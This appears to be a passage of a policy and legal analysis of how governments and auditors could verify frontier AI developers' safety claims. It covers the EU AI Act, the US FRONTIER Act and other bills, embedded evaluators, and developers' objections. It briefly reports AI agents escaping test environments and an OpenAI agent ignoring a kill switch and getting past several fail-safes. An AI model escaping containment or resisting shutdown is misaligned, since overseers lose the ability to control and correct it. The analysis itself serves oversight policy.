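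There are no public reports of a refusal, and the Commission has not published the replies, so outsiders cannot judge how complete they were. The Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 by early December. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

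It is too early to read this as reluctance. The Commission could hardly call the answers insufficient before reading them, although it could have evaluated a model on the ground of systemic risk. It may also have been unready. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still building secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' statements. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that it does have scientific help, including a panel of 60 experts and a lead adviser from Oxford, Alessandro Abate. But the employee-level access in the July regulation remains untried, and nobody knows whether a developer would grant it without resisting.

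The companies may also have a good legal defence. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, but this would give the Commission authority only after the escape. Bloomberg's sources suggest another theory, that the incidents were failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's text supports this theory better, because Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, but a court would still have to reconcile the theory with the exemption for testing.

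Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon also show how hard it is to check that companies' incident reports are complete. She said that companies do report incidents but that the Commission lacks an overall picture, partly because the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 140,000 of its own test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The Commission can ask for the records of those runs and the search method, but it can't question the engineers who did the search.

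Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, which could worsen tensions with the Trump administration. Proceedings would bring a fine closer but would not change the Commission's investigative powers.

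## What federal bills would let the administrator or its auditors do

Most of the federal proposals of 2026 would have private auditors examine frontier developers and officials read the auditors' reports. A few would have the government itself examine models. Congress has passed none of them, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

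The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. They split up the draft because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte introduced the safety rules for frontier models as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

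### Three tiers of developer

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer must also register, publish a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. This tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years.
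- A "very large" developer must also hire an **independent verification organization (IVO)**, a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether its precautions are adequate. This tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same three years.

Precautions count as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves an IVO a lot of room for judgement.

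The administrator would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, license the IVOs and receive the filings. The bill authorizes no money for the office beyond a registration fee. The June draft gave the job to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

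### What the auditors may see

The June draft had IVOs audit developers at least twice a year, and whenever CAISI's director asked, with full access to records, personnel and systems. Section 5 of the July bill still gives an IVO access to records, personnel and systems on request, and section 4 gives the yearly auditor much the same access. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill leaves out personnel and systems, mentioning only "unredacted materials, records, and assessments".

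Two other changes since June matter more, and the first is which developers need a licensed IVO. The June draft required one for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A company that earns $1 billion a year falls well short of the July threshold, so it would need only the yearly auditor, who doesn't have to hold a licence.

The sponsors also narrowed the auditors' job. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have required IVOs to audit compliance with its transparency section and judge the developer's precautions. Under the July bill, the yearly auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, and the IVO judges whether its precautions are good enough. The bill does not expressly assign anyone to check whether a model report is true. An IVO might well discover a false test score while judging the precautions,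 but it has no instruction to look for one. Illinois's audit is better in this respect because it covers the state's ban on false statements.

It is also unclear whether "systems" includes the model itself. An IVO would have a good argument that it does, because to get a licence it must submit a plan listing the benchmarks it will use, and most benchmarks are tests run on a model. A developer could reply that the drafters named model access when they meant it, as in section 9, which restricts state laws and refers expressly to "access to an AI model, model weights, training data, source code". The Under Secretary could probably settle the question in her minimum requirements for assessments, but it would be safer for Congress to add models to the list in section 5.

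The developer may require the yearly auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking, as in Illinois. Any restrictions it places on an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and the IVO must describe any serious limit on its access in its report.

An IVO must report at least every six months, but the bill doesn't tie the IVO's work to model releases, so a developer could launch a model the day after an assessment. If the IVO then learned that the model's new abilities had made its earlier conclusions outdated, it would have seven days to report this.

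### What the Under Secretary may demand

The July text gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power, no right to enter a developer's premises or question its staff, and no right to run a model. She couldn't create these powers by regulation, since only a statute can grant them. The June draft was no stronger on model access. It directed CAISI to assess AI systems using public or "voluntarily provided" information and the IVOs' reports.

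The FRONTIER Act gives the administrator more documents than any state office receives. When a developer redacts a framework or model report, it must send her the full version. She gets each IVO report at the same time as the developer, so the developer can't soften it first. She can also ask for the unredacted report and its supporting materials, which is roughly what PCAOB inspectors get from an audit firm. Her access to the yearly audits is less clear, because one clause gives her only the redacted report, while another seems to entitle her to the full text of anything a developer redacts before publishing.

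The Under Secretary could also get records through incident reports. The bill counts unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so an escape like the one in July would be much harder to leave out. The Under Secretary may require additional information in these reports by regulation, so she could probably make developers attach the relevant logs. This wouldn't help her with a developer that reported nothing.

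Section 5 sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that violate any of the subsections on a list. The list omits subsection (n), the duty to give the Under Secretary unredacted reports and supporting materials, and subsection (l), the duty to keep them for five years. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the list does include subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and which a developer could hardly violate. The US Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance with the omitted duties, but until a judge ruled, a developer that refused would pay only its legal fees.

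### Following up a false score

Suppose the developer of the invented model is in the very large tier. An employee tells the Under Secretary that a run of the Pathogen Laboratory Test on 3 March scored 64 percent, although the published report gives 41. With a subpoena, she could demand the log of that run from the developer. Under the July bill, she would have to go through the IVO:

1. She asks for the IVO's supporting materials. If the IVO copied all the test logs, she may have her answer within days. If its staff only read the results on the developer's screens, it has no log to give her.
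2. She orders an extra assessment. The bill allows this if it is necessary to validate an IVO's findings, to check on corrective actions or to monitor significant changes in risk. If the IVO never made a finding about the score, she has to argue that a hidden result above the developer's 60 percent threshold is a significant change in risk.
3. The IVO requests the log. If the developer refuses, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million a day. A full year of refusal would cost at most $365 million, or 1.8 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year.
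4. The IVO reports what it found. The Attorney General can then sue over the false statement, but he must prove that the developer made it knowingly.

If the IVO is diligent, this could be quicker than a contested subpoena. The Under Secretary could improve her chances by requiring IVOs to keep the raw output of every test they review, because she could then ask for it as supporting material.

But if the developer were merely large, there would be no IVO. The Under Secretary could read the yearly audit report but not order an extra assessment, and the auditor would have had no duty to check the score. The employee would also be taking a risk by coming forward, because the July bill has no whistleblower protection. The June draft included it in a separate section.

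### What an agency loses when only a private auditor has access

An official who depends on an auditor can't follow up on a surprising answer. If a manager tells the IVO that he approved a release after a "quick look", the Under Secretary may read in a report that management reviewed the release, and she can't ask him how long he looked. The manager also wasn't under oath, and the federal false-statement law less clearly covers a lie told to a private company than one told to an official.

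The developer also chooses and pays the IVO. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary and does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO it finds too demanding. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes outside evaluators as already facing a lopsided balance of power and potential conflicts of interest.

The main check on a lax IVO is the loss of its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives IVOs a real incentive to be careful, but the inadequacy may become evident only after something has gone wrong. Revocation would also be awkward if only two or three organizations held licences. Victims could seldom sue an IVO, because the bill makes it immune unless its willful misconduct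 caused a death or serious injury.

Officials who never test models will also struggle to judge the reports they receive. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that test results are informative outside the settings tested. An Under Secretary whose staff had run such tests would be better able to notice when an IVO had concluded too much from its results.

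Private auditors can hire at market salaries, and several competing organizations may try methods that one government office would not. The bill also lets the Under Secretary order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, a check that Illinois lacks. But the case for building an industry of auditors is weaker when there are few companies to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a similar framework, suggests that with roughly five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. It also warns that a requirement for government assessment would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, and CAISI is still small.

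Congress could leave routine assessments to IVOs and also give the Under Secretary the power to demand any record, interview any employee and repeat any test herself. She would rarely need this power if the IVOs did their job, and they would know she could check their work.

### Emergency orders without investigators

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is in Section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. A developer that breaks an order can be fined up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully breaks one can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

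But the section gives the Secretary no means of collecting evidence. If the Secretary has published relevant assessment methods, the department must apply them before making a finding, but the developer has no duty to provide the model. At a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Most of that evidence would presumably come from an IVO, which must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also require access for government testers as a condition of lifting an order, but only after declaring an emergency.

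A Secretary who suspects a serious problem can shut a model down but can't demand the test results that would show whether the suspicion is right. Without those results, the Secretary might wait too long out of caution or act recklessly on a rumour.

Lesser problems have no comparable remedy. If an IVO recommends a correction, the developer must describe what it has done or will do, and the IVO must give an opinion on whether that is enough, but Section 5 doesn't expressly require the developer to make the correction. Even Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO model and welcomed the bill, wants the government to have more tools for closing gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

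Section 8 would also bar federal officials, including the President, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. If officials repeated June's export-control action against Fable 5 and relied substantially on such a risk, the developer could ask a court to block the action.

Anthropic has been lobbying for its own draft bill, which would let a judge decide whether to halt a model's release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, relaying *Politico*, describes private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department who would periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay them if the payment did not affect their independence. An evaluator that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to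 halt the release. No other agency could stop a model. A judge would be a better safeguard against political misuse than the Secretary of Commerce, but the department would still depend on a private evaluator for its evidence.

### Bills that would have the government test models

The clearest model for government testing, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is older than any of these bills. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that they would have to hand over code, training data, model weights and design details on request. Developers that did not comply could not deploy their models, and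 LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the fine at $1 million or more a day. Under the July bill, $1 million a day is the maximum fine for denying an IVO access.

The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would be well suited to checking capability claims, because government testers with a model's weights could fine-tune it and study its internals. However, the bill sets up the testing programme to give Congress data for future regulation, not to check those claims. An administrator would also need a duty to compare the test results with what developers had published.

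The American AI Security Act would add a review by the National Security Agency, which already decides which models the voluntary June executive order covers. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects developers from an endless review, but it also rewards them for cooperating slowly. The review period should therefore start only when testers have working access to the right version of the model.

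Sixty days would be enough for the 50-day run of 3,000 long trials worked out earlier, but 30 days would allow only about 1,800.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require government approval before a model is released. An agency with this power would have less need to subpoena test results, because a developer that withheld them couldn't expect approval. The agency would still need subpoenas for information about incidents after release, because the developer would already have approval and couldn't lose it unless the law also let the agency withdraw it.

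Separately, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies and describes them as one of the most promising suggestions.

The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators work inside the companies, the closest any of these proposals comes to resident inspection. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and are still taking advice on the text. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority over dangerous models among the planned provisions. Maloy describes the checking only as "an outside set of eyes". The text will need to specify whether evaluators may run unreleased models, read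 unpublished results and speak to staff in private, because without these rights they would learn little that the company did not want them to know.

Representative Josh Gottheimer also favours mandatory government review of the most advanced models. He has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X that opposes a single government gatekeeper.

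Some bills would add new duties that someone would have to verify. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of shutting them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A written shutdown procedure is weak evidence that the shutdown works, so an inspector would have to watch a live one. Tom's Hardware mentions an OpenAI agent that failed to respond to a kill switch and got past several fail-safes until someone intervened manually.

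### What the states would give up

The powers Congress leaves out of a federal law matter more if that law stops states from adding them. Section 9 of the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

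The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit. A state might argue that a law already in force imposes nothing new, and the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, describes it as overriding "new state laws". The state would probably lose, because the bill also forbids states to *enforce* such obligations and the sponsors' summary shows that they meant to cover existing laws. Congress could avoid the lawsuit by adding a few words to the bill.

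Section 9 would also stop a state from making developers give outsiders access to models, weights or test results for a safety assessment. New York, for instance, could not give its new centre at Binghamton University a legal right to test frontier models. The bill would not give the federal Under Secretary the power to demand such access either.

State attorneys general could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, such as consumer-protection statutes, and use the investigative powers those laws provide. They could also sign up to receive federal incident and IVO reports, and could sue under the federal act unless the US Attorney General had already done so. Only the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could demand the IVO's supporting materials.

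The June draft's freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Bullock called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption of state laws made it "net-negative as written". The July bill preempts fewer kinds of state law, but with no end date.

Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her party will control both chambers from January, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation and could veto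 a bill.

None of the reported changes would give federal officials subpoena power or access to models, but they would let states give their own officials such powers. California, for example, could keep its transparency law and add a right for state officials to inspect developers. Disputes would still arise about which law is stricter. The federal bill has licensed IVOs, for example, while Illinois's auditors check for false statements, so a court might have to compare the two laws provision by provision.

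The SAFE AI Act would also leave room for stronger state laws. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling".

| Proposal | Who examines the developer, and what they may see | When | If the developer refuses | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Licensed IVO; records, staff and systems | Twice a year, and at the request of CAISI's director | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Blocked for three years |
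| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed IVO for very large developers, unlicensed auditor for all large ones; records, staff and systems | IVO every six months or more often, and on the Under Secretary's order; auditor yearly | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Blocked, with no end date |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision as reported | Private auditors; details unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Survive |
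| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluator; the company and its models | Periodically | Unclear | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Government evaluators inside the company; access not yet settled | Continuously, if evaluators are resident | Civil penalties | Survive |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency; the model | Up to 60 days before release | Unclear | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act | Federal government; details unclear | Before release | No approval to release | Unclear |
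| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Department of Energy; code, data and weights | Before release | At least $1 million a day, and no release | Unclear |

### The White House accord

Some developers have voluntarily promised to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". They reportedly have until 31 December to hire the auditors.

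The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Officials cannot use the accord to make a developer open its files, nor can auditors use it to get access that a developer refuses.

It could have a modest legal effect through consumer-protection law. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its safety practices when none had, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. A vaguer promise to work with an auditor would be harder to enforce.

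The wording also gives companies a lot of choice. An "auditor or evaluator" could be a research group that spends two months attacking an unreleased model, or an accounting firm that reads the safety policy and checks that it is signed.

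## Developers' objections to compulsory verification

Under a voluntary promise like the White House accord, a company can pick its own evaluator and negotiate the terms. Compulsory verification would remove that choice, and developers and their allies object to it, citing trade secrets, security, free speech, delay and political abuse. Each objection is much stronger against some powers than against others.

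### Trade secrets

A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars finding a training method that a rival could copy from a page of notes. If the notes leak, no court can make the rival forget the method. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working in their offices might later take proprietary information to competitors. Government testers could pose the same risk if they changed jobs.

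The leading case on secrets that companies give to the government is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to send its research on pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell them. It objected to the agency disclosing that research and using it to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. Whether it has taken them depends largely on what the company could reasonably expect when it handed them over, and the Court sorted Monsanto's data by date:

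- **Before October 1972**, no statute clearly promised pesticide makers secrecy, so disclosure took nothing from Monsanto.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978**, the law promised to protect data that a company had marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- **After September 1978**, the law said what the agency could use and disclose. Monsanto submitted its data anyway, in exchange for permission to sell, so it had no claim.

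Even for the middle period, Monsanto could only seek compensation, not stop the programme. Congress can therefore avoid most of the problem by stating the terms in an AI statute before developers submit anything. A developer would answer that selling software is ordinary commerce and that permission to sell it is not a special benefit. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from raisin growers in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). But this argument helps mainly against publication and much less against an official who reads the files in confidence.

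Two other laws protect the information officials read. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and loses their job. The act mostly doesn't cover outside contractors, so an AI statute should extend the same penalty to them. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request agency records, but its exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), which concerned a newspaper's request for food-stamp sales figures from individual shops, the Supreme Court dropped lower courts' requirement of proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. It held that the exemption applies at least where the owner keeps the information private and the government has promised to keep it private too. Unpublished test logs would easily qualify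 if the AI statute included that promise.

These laws don't help when the secret is also the evidence for an official's finding. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. If an official finds that a secret training technique taught a model to hide its mistakes, she can publish that conclusion, but outsiders have to take her word for it.

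It is also hard to stop officials from using what they remember in a later job. Barring them from working for a rival for a year or two would help, but it would make recruiting harder for an agency that already pays less than the companies do.

### xAI's suit against California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, has taken the trade-secret objection to court. Its target is California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI. The summary covers matters such as the sources and approximate size of the datasets and whether the developer bought or licensed them. It doesn't include model weights or the data itself.

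xAI sued on 29 December 2025 over California's law requiring disclosure of generative AI training data. In its motion, xAI called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued in generalities and had not shown how its datasets differed from competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which weakens xAI's case, though xAI's data could still be more unusual than theirs.

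xAI's best point concerns timing. The California law also covers systems that developers built and released before the legislature passed it, so they had no chance to weigh the terms first. Given how much *Monsanto* depends on expectations, a verification statute would be safer if it applied only to later models or kept older records confidential.

xAI appealed, and a Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's arguments and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026) in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

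### Compelled speech

xAI also argues that California is forcing it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Judge Bernal took this claim more seriously. He wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, according to MLex (2026).

Two earlier California cases help the company. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a law that required anti-abortion pregnancy centres to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court found that these reports went beyond facts about a product and probably forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects.

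Experts disagree about whether a language model could help kill thousands of people, so a developer can argue that a law requiring it to publish its safety assessment forces it to take a side. The argument is weaker for a test score. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court did not question the legality of requiring factual and uncontroversial disclosures about products, and "the model scored 41 percent" is closer to that kind of disclosure than "the model cannot materially help a novice."

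The outcome of xAI's appeal may depend on how closely the judges examine the law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes three possible tests. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The lower court used an intermediate test, and California wants a more lenient one, which requires little more than that the law be reasonable. Lawyers told Transformer that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

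Verification powers are easier to defend against a compelled-speech objection than disclosure requirements are. An official who demands existing logs or runs the model herself isn't asking the company to say anything new. If she then publishes her findings, they are the government's speech. Congress could even require developers to file their risk assessments confidentially and let the agency publish its own conclusions.

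Keeping disclosures confidential doesn't always make a disclosure rule lawful, though. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's rule that charities must privately give the state the names of their major donors. The state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential filings online, and it rarely used the names to investigate anyone. Test logs don't expose donors to harassment, but an agency that collects everything, uses little of it and leaks some would invite a similar challenge.

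The remaining speech objection mostly threatens the requirement to publish reports. If courts struck down that requirement, an agency could keep all its investigative powers but have far fewer public claims to check.

### Security

Verification adds logins, laptops and stored transcripts that could be stolen, and government offices have a poor record of protecting such things. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from one of its own evaluators, Apollo Research, because of security risks.

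Experienced evaluators have security failures too. METR (2026) described two of its own in August. In March, a flaw in a researcher's app silently turned off its login check. Attackers exploited the flaw to steal a key to a developer's public models, and over three weeks they used credits worth about $600,000. In May, another flaw could have exposed some outputs from sensitive models, though METR believes the hackers then probing its systems never found it. The attackers got no weights and, as far as METR knows, no confidential data. But these failures happened despite METR's earlier investment in security, and a new government office would probably make mistakes too.

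Most of the risk goes away if testers work on the developer's own machines or in its secure room, because the agency then holds no weights to steal. Outside testers can also improve security. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. When combined with an attack that hijacks the agent, they worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using.

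Testing on the developer's machines creates a different conflict. The developer wants to log everything testers do in case one of them steals something, but the testers object because the log would show the developer their secret questions. The European Commission can order the developer to turn logging off, which seems too generous to the testers. A better compromise might be an encrypted log that the developer stores but can open only with a judge's permission after a suspected theft.

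The agency would also hold a list of each model's weaknesses, which would be valuable even to an attacker who didn't have the weights. The agency would have to guard that list as carefully as any classified file.

### Delay and cost

Developers compete to release first and dislike being slowed down. President Trump has also "bristled" at measures that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

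A 30-day review is long by the industry's standards. METR's *Updates* dates the summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 June 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol 88 days later, on 22 September, so a 30-day review would last about a third of that interval.

A 30-day review would take about a third of the 88 days between launches, but it wouldn't necessarily cut the number of models by a third. If every model were reviewed for 30 days, each would reach customers a month later. The gap between launches could stay at 88 days because the developer can train the next model during the review. The review can also overlap with the developer's own final tests. If those take 20 days and both start together, the review delays the launch by only 10 days.

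If a new model would bring in an extra $2 billion a year, a 10-day delay would cost about $55 million in sales, and a 30-day delay about $164 million. Those are large sums, but domestic rivals would face the same delay. Foreign rivals would also face it in the United States if the rule covered every model sold there, but not in other markets.

Waiting for a review could harm developers more than the review itself. If an agency with two testing teams received five models on the same day, and each model needed one team for 30 days, the fifth would wait 60 days and finish on day 90. CAISI's yearly budget is only about a seventh of the $71 million in funding commitments that METR's updates page reports for six months. A deadline after which the developer may launch, as in the American AI Security Act, limits the delay, but it would let models through unchecked if the agency were understaffed.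 Congress would need to fund the testers properly and exempt urgent security fixes from the wait.

The objection that verification delays launches applies only to review before release. Demands for documents, inspections and tests of models already on sale take staff time and add legal fees, but they don't delay a launch.

### Political misuse

Officials who can read a company's files can make trouble for a company they dislike. They can demand far more than they need, leak embarrassing material, or keep finding reasons to retest a model. Developers have some grounds for worry, since a judge found in 2025 that the FTC had probably used an investigative demand to retaliate against Media Matters.

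The risk extends to both parties and to state governments. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue its claim that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy. New York's AI office is now part of the same department. An appeals court later held that the official was personally immune from damages, so a target that wins on the principle may still not be compensated.

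The usual reply is that a judge can narrow a subpoena or refuse a warrant. Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department halt a model only if it persuaded a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Congress could also bar the agency from passing a developer's files to officials who award contracts or set export controls, unless the files show evidence of a crime. An inspector general could check who had opened which files.

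Court review is slow, and a company can lose customers while it waits to be proved right. I would not dismiss that cost.

Yet developers already face political pressure without a verification law. Examples include the export controls on Fable 5 and the reported request in September to keep new models from British testers. No published procedure governed the September request. A statute with written limits would give a company something to cite in court, but this would help only if officials could not return to informal pressure when the statute restricted them.

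### The pledges to host outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI said they should have editorial independence.

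Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications in private negotiations on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Either position would be an improvement on the arrangement METR (2026) disclosed in June, under which OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

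Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners stationed in large banks. METR's access is similar, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can ask its evaluators to leave.

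OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | Subject | Team or time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | Anthropic may redact narrow categories; METR may publicly question the redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | One review so far under this scheme | Needs Anthropic's approval |
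| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
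| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Unclear | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

These are real investigations by capable groups, but the evaluators have much less access than an employee. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that evaluators may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

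The more important gap is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The process claims in its safety framework are therefore as hard for outsiders to verify as before.

OpenAI's staff may also be nervous about talking. In October the company dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right. An employee who answers a lawful subpoena has a much better defence against such a dismissal than one who volunteers information.

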